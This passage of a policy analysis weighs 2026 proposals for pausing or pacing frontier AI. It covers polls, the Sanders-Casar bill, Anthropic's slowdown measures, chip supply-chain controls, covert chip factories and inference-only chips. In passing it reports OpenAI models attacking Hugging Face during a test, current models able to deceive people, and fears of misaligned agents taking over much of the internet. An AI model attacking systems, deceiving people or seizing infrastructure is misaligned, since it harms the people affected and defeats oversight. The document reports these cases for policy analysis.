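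An earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, is harder to interpret. Just under two thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and nearly three quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. At least a third of the sample must have supported both. These people may have wanted a pause first and slow development later. Or they may have approved of any proposal that sounded cautious, in which case the figure for the pause is little help to Congress in choosing a policy.

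Few respondents are likely to know the difference between training a model and running one. Some may oppose a pause on AI development because they think they would lose a chatbot they use every day, while others may support it because they hope it would stop an employer from replacing staff with software. A pause would do neither, and the published figures don't show which mistake is more common.

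Quinnipiac did find 73 percent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, the danger Krueger has in mind. But when it asked which worried them more, 52 percent named people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent named AI agents doing so on their own. Krueger's case for a pause depends mostly on the second danger. A pause would keep criminals from getting more capable models but leave the current ones in use, so voters who worry mainly about misuse might find it did less than they had hoped.

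Respondents can also give firm-sounding answers about matters they seldom think about. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about. The poll was for a new organization that Alex Bores launched after the AI industry targeted him in his unsuccessful run for Congress. Bores had no obvious reason to want AI ranked low, and the result resembles the Cygnal pollster's finding. Opinions held this lightly can change once opponents begin to advertise. The AI Policy Institute moved support for a ban by 42 points just by describing a different alternative.

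The consistency of the results is good evidence against some of these doubts. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll said AI development was moving too fast. Earlier that year, Fox News found that six in ten registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too fast, while only 6 percent thought it was moving too slowly. Half of the voters in the Bores poll also said AI was moving too fast. If people were answering without thought, "too slow" answers would not be rare in poll after poll. These views also predate September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the company was gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown.

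Agreement among pollsters on questions about the pace of AI development does not show that Americans want a pause, however. Separate polls by Quinnipiac, CBS News and the AI Policy Institute each found that stopping came second to a milder policy when people could choose one, which counts against Krueger. News events do not explain the differences between polls well either. Data for Progress released its 68 percent result the day after the Anthropic researcher resigned, so most of its respondents had probably answered before the news. Politico began polling the following week, when public alarm should have been greater, and found 48 percent. Differences in the samples may have contributed, but the choices each poll offered are a more likely reason.

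### From opinion to a mandate

In the available polls, more people choose a pause than business as usual when those are the only options, but this doesn't show that Americans of all political stripes favor a pause. The preference is clear among Democrats but less certain among Republicans, because the Data for Progress and Politico polls disagree about how much of the right shares it. When strict safety standards are also an option, most people in both parties prefer them to a pause. In October, Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos finding that most voters wanted the government to write new regulations for AI, and Krueger's phrase fits regulation better than a pause. The Journal and CNBC polls could strengthen his case if their questions offered similar alternatives and a pause still won, but the article does not say that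 they did.

Even if polls showed a clear majority for a pause, the election would be a mandate for one only if voters knew which candidates supported it and chose among them partly for that reason. This is unlikely in most races because AI ranks low among voters' concerns. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue either. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither to do a good job.

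Congress can act without a mandate. Legislators often pass laws on subjects that few people vote on, and they worry mainly about whether a law will anger their constituents. The polls are more encouraging for Krueger on this point. Only 31 percent of Politico's respondents wanted development to continue, and only 25 percent of those in the Data for Progress poll opposed the Sanders-Casar bill. A member of Congress who voted for a pause could probably defend it at home, though that could become harder if an opponent raised the issue of China. It would also depend on the kind of pause, because people who would accept one until Congress passes safety rules may not accept an indefinite one.

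## What kinds of pause are being proposed in Washington?

Between March and September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed three different halts. His March bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would stop construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. In August he wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development voluntarily, and warned that lawmakers would step in if they didn't, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill that would halt advanced AI development. Someone could consistently support any one of these proposals and oppose the other two.

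People in Washington now use "pause" for anything from a six-week delay at one company to a worldwide halt in training. The proposals differ in what stops, who must stop, what ends the halt, and who enforces it.

### A halt with no fixed end

Krueger's proposal is the broadest. In the Guardian in September 2026, he called for an "immediate, indefinite, and international moratorium". It would not wait for a new regulator, and governments would enforce it through the hardwired pause. He sets no end date because he thinks the underlying problem is unsolved. "We just don't know how to build it safely," he said in August, in Democracy Now!'s *Amid Growing Fears of Rogue AI* (2026). A fixed end date would make little sense on his view, since nobody can predict when a scientific discovery will happen. But a moratorium could name the evidence that would end it, such as a tested method for keeping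 a superhuman system under control. Without that, legislators can't tell whether the halt is likely to last years or decades.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also wants to stop soon but has a plan for starting again. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing to China. Lifland and Krueger would therefore want much the same thing from Congress in January, but a year later they might disagree about whether companies should resume.

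Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has called for a pause on day one. A starting date puts pressure on colleagues, but Congress would still have to specify in a bill which training runs would stop and what would allow them to resume.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Of the bills before Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes closest to an AI pause. It would permanently ban superintelligence, but its definition of the term changed during September. Sanders and Casar's first summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in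 most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model that merely equaled people at most office work would fall under the first version but not clearly under the second. The ban's scope also depends on which people are the standard. If it is the average person, a court might find some products already on sale illegal, but the ban would apply much later if it is the best expert in each field.

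The temporary pause has a more precise limit, covering systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The earlier example of a 100-billion-weight model trained on 10 trillion pieces of text needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would fall below the limit, but the same model trained on 17 trillion pieces would exceed it. Ten thousand chips running at the top speed of an H100 would perform 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days, though real training runs are slower. Most university projects would stay far below the limit. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of medical breakthroughs the technology might bring, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

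This kind of limit caps the amount of calculation that goes into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. If the pause lasted several years, a company could build a model more capable than today's best without reaching 10²⁵ operations, unless the government lowered the limit.

The bill also covers what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Roll Call describes the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign to watch for. Unlike an AI pause, which would leave existing models in use, an outright ban could take some of them off the market, because they can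 already deceive people. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the models of 2023 were not capable of significant deception, and that "the picture is totally different" today.

The pause, which Sanders and Casar call temporary, would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Its length would therefore depend more on politics than on progress in safety research. A president who disliked the law could end the pause within months by filling the posts quickly and issuing permissive rules, but it could last many years if a president neglected the department or Congress refused to fund it.

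After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public. For violations, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forcing a company to dissolve. They compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

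These penalties would apply under American law, so other countries could continue. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls, but the domestic halt doesn't depend on either. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Krueger wants the whole world to stop, while this bill would have the United States stop first and then try to persuade other countries.

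Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrain. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". If his group won't endorse the bill, members of Congress who worry less about superintelligence will be harder to win over.

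### Slowing down instead of stopping

In July 2026 more than 1,100 AI company staff signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adopted the phrase for his September essay and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would continue building more capable models but take longer over each one so that safety work could keep up.

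Amodei gives two reasons for the change of speed. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable AI agents could take over much of the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

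He also says he would not have supported a slowdown in 2023, when campaigners first asked for a pause, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models do show such behavior, so he believes an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk. That estimate is useful for judging the measures he has since proposed.

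Anthropic's position on a full pause has shifted, at least in tone. In June, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of frontier models. By the end of November, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. A pause that bound every country would answer only the first of these reasons. Krueger rejects the third outright, which largely explains why they disagree about policy.

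The November essay proposes five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. The speed limit, the most concrete of the five, would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research. Anthropic has started with an experimental 14-day wait.

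Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this idea in the AI Futures Project's model of how quickly AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. The numbers depend on the assumptions of one forecasting model, but the mechanism is plausible. A 126-day delay is about a third of the shorter delay that Amodei thinks would help.

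Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, and that customers kept the models they already had. Anthropic is separately holding back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

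*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. Both can be right. Anthropic may lose much of its lead over a rival in six weeks, but the rival keeps training and Anthropic continues its own smaller-scale research, so a halt at one company mainly changes which company builds more powerful AI first.

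It is also hard to check. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would reveal it if the pause were fake. Evaluators with access to the company's training plans could find out, and Anthropic has begun to let some evaluators in.

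Critics who want a full stop were unimpressed. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the 14-day offer, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to who sets the pace more than to the pace itself, arguing that the company now winning the race should not decide how fast everyone goes. Amodei answers that he wants legislation too. In his November essay, he says a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points, though he thinks Anthropic's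 safety standards are still far too low.

### Blocking a dangerous model

Three other proposals in Congress would regulate frontier AI without a general pause. Transformer compared them in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

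Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, has one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

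By the time a company asks for approval to release a model, it has finished most of the training and may have been using the model internally for months. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so requiring approval before release would not by itself have prevented the attack. Such a rule would do more against misuse by the public. In a Quinnipiac poll, more Americans said they feared that kind of misuse than said they feared AI agents acting on their own.

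The SAFE AI Act's limits on growth apply earlier. If the government set the permitted growth rate close to zero, the limits would in effect pause AI, though companies would surely challenge in court whether the law allowed that. The larger problem is that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, so a law signed in January 2027 would take full effect around July 2028. The danger that worried Amodei in September could arrive sooner, by September 2027.

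In June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to withdraw its most capable models for about three weeks. The order cut off customers' access to existing models but did not restrict training, which is close to the opposite of an AI pause. It is a good precedent for blocking a release but a weak one for stopping development, because customers can see whether a company still offers a model but can't see whether it is training a new one.

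| Proposal or action | What stops | Who must stop | What ends the halt | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's moratorium | Development of more capable AI | Developers in every country | No fixed end | Governments, through chips |
| AI Futures Project's pause | AI research and development | US developers first, others by agreement | A slowdown deal, or the failure of talks | Governments |
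| Sanders-Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently; other systems at 10²⁵ operations or more temporarily | Developers under US law | For the temporary part, a staffed department with clear rules | Department of AI and the courts |
| Sanders's March bill | Construction of new data centers | Builders in the US | A law protecting the public from AI | Federal government |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Use of a new model for AI research | Frontier AI companies | 60 to 90 days | Federal government |
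| Anthropic's own wait | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Anthropic | 14 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's training delay | Pretraining of one model | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| SAFE AI Act | Growth in capabilities above a limit, if the government sets one; dangerous models | Frontier AI companies | The regulator's decision | Commerce Department regulator |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Its developer | Approval | Commerce Department regulator |
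| FRONTIER Act | A model the government finds dangerous | Its developer | The regulator's decision | Commerce Department regulator |
| June 2026 order | Use of Anthropic's top models | Anthropic | Lasted about three weeks | Federal government |

### What could become law

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill that addresses public anxieties about AI and could push one through, though the White House may not welcome it.

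Even when a majority of senators support a bill, opponents can usually block a vote on it unless 60 of the 100 agree to end debate. If the bill passes both houses, President Trump can veto it, and in September he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes. Democrats can't reach those numbers without many Republicans, and they could not count on all of their own members to support the Sanders-Casar bill.

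Congress often attaches smaller measures to the annual defense bill, which presidents are reluctant to reject. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode the veto within days. A requirement to test models might become law this way, but a new cabinet department and a nationwide halt to training would be much larger additions.

The measures with the widest support would not stop anything by themselves. Common Dreams mentions the Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced by Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler, which would have the federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. Putting evaluators inside AI companies is a stronger measure with unusually broad backing. It appears in the SAFE AI Act, Anthropic has begun doing it voluntarily, and Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the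 industry. If Trump signs any significant AI law in 2027, it is more likely to cover this kind of inspection than a pause.

Krueger would consider that far too little, but it could make a later pause easier to enforce. Evaluators who already know a company's training plans could report whether it had stopped. This would work only at companies the government knows about and can compel to admit evaluators. Finding a developer in another country, or one training a model in secret, would require some other method.

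## Why target chips rather than data centers?

A data center moratorium limits where companies can install new AI computers, but not what they do with the computers they already have. Krueger doesn't argue this at length, but rough arithmetic supports him. A moratorium could still slow AI considerably.

### What a ban on new buildings would and wouldn't stop

A construction ban would let existing data centers keep training AI models. The largest already hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, part of the online material for a book that argues for a worldwide halt. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would reach the Sanders-Casar bill's limit of 10²⁵ operations in about three days, and could complete a training run 100 times that size in ten months.

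Unless the ban also covered upgrades, the owner could install better chips without adding a building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a site that replaced all its chips after four years could do about 6.5 times as much calculation with the same power supply. Replacing 100,000 chips at around $30,000 each, the price of an H100, would cost $3 billion, and newer chips may need better cooling.

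A local data center ban can send developers to another state, and a national one would send some of them abroad. Washington could bar them from exporting the chips, but it would then be controlling chips rather than buildings. Companies can also spread one training run over several smaller sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The most capable models are far larger, so this method cannot yet replace a big data center, but it is improving quickly.

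Better training methods would weaken a construction ban, just as they would erode the bill's limit. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range is wide because researchers measure this progress in different ways, but even a factor of 3 is faster than chips improve.

Suppose the number of AI chips would otherwise double every year, and a ban froze it. Chips would still improve by 1.6 times a year and algorithms by 3 times, so the effective compute available for training would grow by 4.8 times a year instead of 9.6. Three years of progress would then take about four years and four months.

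The real delay could be longer, because the calculation assumes that companies replace every chip every year, which they could hardly afford. A company with a fixed stock of chips would also have to choose between serving more customers and training new models, and its researchers would have less compute for experiments. Minevich may therefore have been right to tell readers after the election to prepare for an "AI slowdown". But this slowdown would not be a pause, and it would come partly from blocking inference data centers, which an AI pause would allow.

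### How companies make an AI chip

Chips are easier to control than data centers because so few companies can make them. Making a chip starts with a design, a set of files describing how to arrange billions of tiny switches on a piece of silicon. Nvidia is the clear leader in design, and Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* also lists AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras among the companies whose designs are in use. Design is the hardest stage to control because the files are easy to copy and the designs of today's training chips would survive any ban.

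A factory, called a fab, then builds the switches on a wafer, a thin silicon disc from suppliers such as Shin-Etsu, Sumco and Siltronic. A lithography machine projects part of the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add material, and the cycle repeats dozens of times. Finer patterns generally need shorter wavelengths of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193-nanometer light, while the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines used to make the best AI chips use 13.5-nanometer light.

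The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it needs a Dutch government permit to export them. Each machine is about the size of a school bus and weighs 200 tons. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, the machine works in a vacuum and steers the light with extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. According to *Building the Pause Button*, an account of the supply chain by the campaign group PauseAI, the machines also have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

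Taiwan matters because its chipmaker TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver the model's weights fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory. Packaging then joins the processor and memory on a shared base with very dense wiring. TSMC dominates this step too. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) see no alternative with comparable scale or yield (the share of chips that work).

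| Step | Main suppliers | Example of cost | Example of time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, then AMD, Google, Amazon and Cerebras | $20 billion for Nvidia to absorb a rival, Groq | Years for a new chip |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with Zeiss mirrors | $200 million to $400 million per machine | More than ten years from ASML's first demonstration machines to mass production |
| Fabrication | TSMC for almost all advanced processors | $20 billion or more per factory | Over four years for TSMC's first Arizona factory |
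| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About $3.9 billion for SK Hynix's planned Indiana plant | About four years from announcement to planned production |
| Packaging | TSMC for most AI chips | $7 billion for Amkor's Arizona site | Over two years from groundbreaking to planned production |

The times for the last three steps are from companies that already knew the business. A newcomer would take longer, and would have to master every step to become independent. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that copying the whole chain would probably take a technologically advanced country more than a decade. The paper presents its ideas as first drafts, but ASML's history makes the estimate plausible.

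### From closing the factories to changing what they make

Krueger's earlier remedy, getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, relied on this concentration. In April 2026 he described it as a plan to "systematically dismantle the compute supply chain". Governments would also shut down much of the business of companies that supply the factories or design the chips. They could compensate the companies and buy back chips missing from official records, perhaps at well above the market price. Countries would check on one another, and might have to watch former chip engineers to make sure they didn't resume their work in secret.

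Krueger argued that if dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build each year, governments may resort to mass surveillance to find whoever is building it, or may bomb data centers in a panic after a disaster. Removing the hardware early, while it is still expensive and concentrated, would avoid both. He thought the United States and China might get most other countries to join them. He saw the United States as the main obstacle because it was ahead and racing hardest.

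Some details were less convincing. Krueger said the mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most high-quality silicon, but they matter because they supply very pure quartz, which manufacturers use to make crucibles for melting silicon. He also expected consumers to lose little besides AI, since phones and laptops had barely improved in years. But TSMC makes processors for phones as well as for AI, so closing its advanced factories would affect far more than chatbots. Inspectors would have to let some production continue, which is more complicated than closing everything.

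The November plan keeps the factories open to make inference-only chips, which Krueger says could not advance AI even if stolen or smuggled abroad. Chipmakers would keep most of their business, so the plan should meet less resistance.

The November plan would be harder to check, though. Inspectors would have to establish what each factory is making, whereas under a ban on operating advanced factories, any that runs is breaking the agreement. The November plan also keeps the machines and engineers ready. A government that controlled such a factory could expel the inspectors and order it to make H100s from the old design. A wafer takes roughly three months to pass through an advanced factory, so the first training chips could be ready in well under a year. Under the April plan, the same government would first have to reopen a factory that had been closed for years.

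### Could a country make AI chips in secret?

Krueger writes that making chips in secret would be extremely difficult because the process is so complex. Researchers who study how to check compliance with agreements mostly agree. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier AI chips infeasible today and expect it to remain so in the coming years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a covert supply chain "very difficult" to build. These researchers may be inclined to think AI can be restrained because they study how to do it, so China's experience is a useful independent test.

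China has strong reasons to build its own supply chain and does not need to hide most of the work. Its companies already do well in machines that etch wafers and deposit material on them, but *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese lithography output was stuck at five DUV machines a year, against 130 from ASML. China's EUV prototype had not made any chips by August 2026.

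In October the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 percent Chinese-made. It produced 15 watts, while the sources in ASML's commercial machines produce several hundred (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a factory using it would make far fewer chips. Li puts the system three to five years from mass production, between late 2029 and late 2031, and says its power and long-term stability still need work. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, also sees China far behind ASML. China would find this technology even harder to develop in secret than it does openly.

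This shows that China cannot yet make the best chips, but someone who cheats might be able to use worse ones. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, without EUV machines, and developers trained many of the leading models of 2022 and 2023 on it. It is about a third as fast as an H100. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, already makes AI chips for Huawei with DUV machines that ASML sold before export controls tightened. ASML can refuse to service those machines, which would gradually disable some of them, but China is becoming less dependent on ASML. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has begun producing its own version of the most advanced DUV type.

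A secret factory could also be small. About 60 chips the size of an A100 fit on a standard wafer. If half of them worked, 10,000 wafers would yield 300,000 chips, with the combined speed of 100,000 H100s. One of TSMC's largest factories processes that many wafers in about three days, while a small line processing 1,000 a month would need ten months. A good DUV machine exposes more than 200 wafers an hour, so even if each wafer needed 50 passes, one machine could keep up with the small line. Five machines a year would therefore be more than enough for a secret factory of this size, though too few to supply a national industry.

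The small line would still need nearly every other kind of machine found in a large factory, engineers who could make the process work, and a supply of high-bandwidth memory, all of which leave traces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for construction in satellite images, unusual purchases of materials and equipment, and specialists who disappear from their usual jobs. Spies and informants could also help. Missing specialists may be the most useful sign, because only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI or chipmaking.

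Observers have already found factories this way. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China* summarizes a Financial Times investigation of three sites in Shenzhen. Reporters used satellite images, visits nearby and accounts from people who knew about the project to identify Huawei as the company behind it. The case shows that journalists can find a chip factory without a spy agency's resources. But these were large new buildings in a city, and the reporters could not have learned from the images alone what the factories would make.

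A careful cheat would therefore use an existing building. China has many legal factories that make chips for cars and appliances, and a small AI line inside one of them would barely change how the factory looks from above or how much electricity it uses. Finding it would take inspectors on the factory floor, with cameras, inventory checks and interviews. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that countries could set up such inspections in less than a year, but this assumes political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Krueger's claim is well supported for the best chips over the next few years. For older chips in a country that already has a chip industry, the claim depends on whether that country admits inspectors.

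### How long would a cheat need?

Arms control negotiators use the term "breakout time" for how long a country would need, after deciding to break an agreement, to obtain what the agreement forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries could notice and respond. For an AI pause, breakout time is how long a cheater would need to reach a dangerous capability. It should be longer than the time others need to discover the cheating, agree on what it means and stop it.

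If the small secret line were already working, its owner would need about 16 months to produce a trained model: about three months to finish the first wafers, ten to make 300,000 chips and perhaps three to train the model. Building the line would first take years, which gives inspectors more time. A country with no chip industry would need much longer still.

Algorithmic progress shortens these times. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by a factor of 3 each year, the cheat would need only a ninth as many chips after two years. The line could make those in just over a month, so breakout time would fall from 16 months to about seven. Secret factories would also become easier to build, because less capable chips would be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a factory would still be easier to find than a hidden data center with the same capability.

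Progress might be slower during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments. But the AI models still in use could help researchers improve the next ones, whereas enriched uranium doesn't speed up further enrichment. *The Closing Window* concludes that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Controlling chips slows a cheater down, but for how long depends on what researchers may still discover and publish.

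The longest delays in these examples come from making chips. A cheater who had hidden enough finished chips before the pause began could start training immediately, and the breakout time would be about three months.

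## How would a hardwired pause with inference-only chips work?

Nearly every AI chip sold today can train models as well as run them, so a hidden stock of finished chips would give a cheater a quick start. The hardwired pause is meant to limit future chips to running models. The proposal comes from the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by two Berkeley professors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday.

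In *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?*, Weinberg (2026) quotes the group's premise that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that someone would detect cheating within a reasonable time. The group asked whether a pause of at least a decade would then be feasible, and concluded that it would. This doesn't make a pause likely, since the group assumes that leaders already want one.

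The plan would switch production to inference-only chips and, over time, take most or all of the older chips out of use. In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that inference-only manufacturing was one to four years away and rated its feasibility as medium. If production of training chips stopped in January 2027 and the replacements took four years, chipmakers would have no new AI chips to sell until 2031, unless governments accepted something less secure in the meantime.

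In Fortune, Krueger writes that the new chips "cannot be used to advance the frontier of AI capabilities". Weinberg quotes the group's own, weaker definition, under which the chips would be "not practically useful for training new frontier AI models". A chip could meet that definition and still be able to train models slowly, or contribute to AI progress in other ways.

How slowly inference-only chips must train depends on how many a cheater has. Ten thousand H100s at top speed would reach the Sanders-Casar bill's limit in under 12 days, while ten thousand inference-only chips that trained at one percent of that speed would need more than three years. But a government that seized a million of them from data centers on its own territory would again need under 12 days, if it could make them work together. A large country might well have a million, since the plan calls for factories to make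 these chips in bulk.

Krueger's article and the working group's definition describe what the chips should do, but not how to build them. The designs below come from chip companies and other researchers, so the working group may prefer a different one.

### Why ordinary chips do both jobs

According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, inference is computationally a subset of training. To produce one piece of text, called a token, a chip multiplies a number by each weight and adds the result to a running total. That is two operations per weight, so the rule of thumb for inference is 2N operations per token for a model with N weights. Training starts with the same calculation, then works backward through the model to calculate each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would have affected the error. This backward pass takes about 4N operations, because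 the chip has to carry the error back through every layer as well as calculate the gradients, and it brings the total for training to about 6N.

Memory differs more than arithmetic does. For inference, a developer can round each weight until it fits in half a byte to two bytes. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and 12 for what engineers call the optimizer state. This consists of a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages of past gradients, which keep the adjustments steady. For a model with a trillion weights, the figures are:

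| | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 2 trillion | 6 trillion |
| Memory for the weights and related numbers | 0.5 to 2 terabytes | 16 terabytes |
| H100s needed to hold them, at 80 gigabytes each | 7 to 25 | 200 |
| Changes to the weights | None | After every training step |

Both jobs also need working memory for the text in progress. Two hundred chips is a small cluster for AI companies, so memory doesn't limit them. They use thousands of chips for speed, which creates another difference between training and inference. As Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, every chip in a training run has to share its results with all the others before the next step can begin. In inference, a group of chips that holds one copy of the model can answer a question without exchanging data with any other group.

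Leaving out the circuits for the backward pass may not be enough to make a chip inference-only. That pass consists mostly of the same multiplications as inference, with the rows and columns of the weights swapped. If a chip accepts any weights, its owner can load the swapped ones as though they were another model.

This is why a chip sold for inference may still be able to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three inference chips, from Groq, Amazon and the maker of the Sohu chip, and warns that an owner could probably repurpose some of them without much effort. Someone had already described doing so with Amazon's. Others may be harder to convert because they perform operations in an inflexible order. NVIDIA describes its Groq 3 chip this way, saying that software plans the movement of data in advance so the chip runs predictably. But NVIDIA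 chose that design to make answers fast, and had no reason to test how hard it would be for a government to train models on the chip.

### Building the model into the chip

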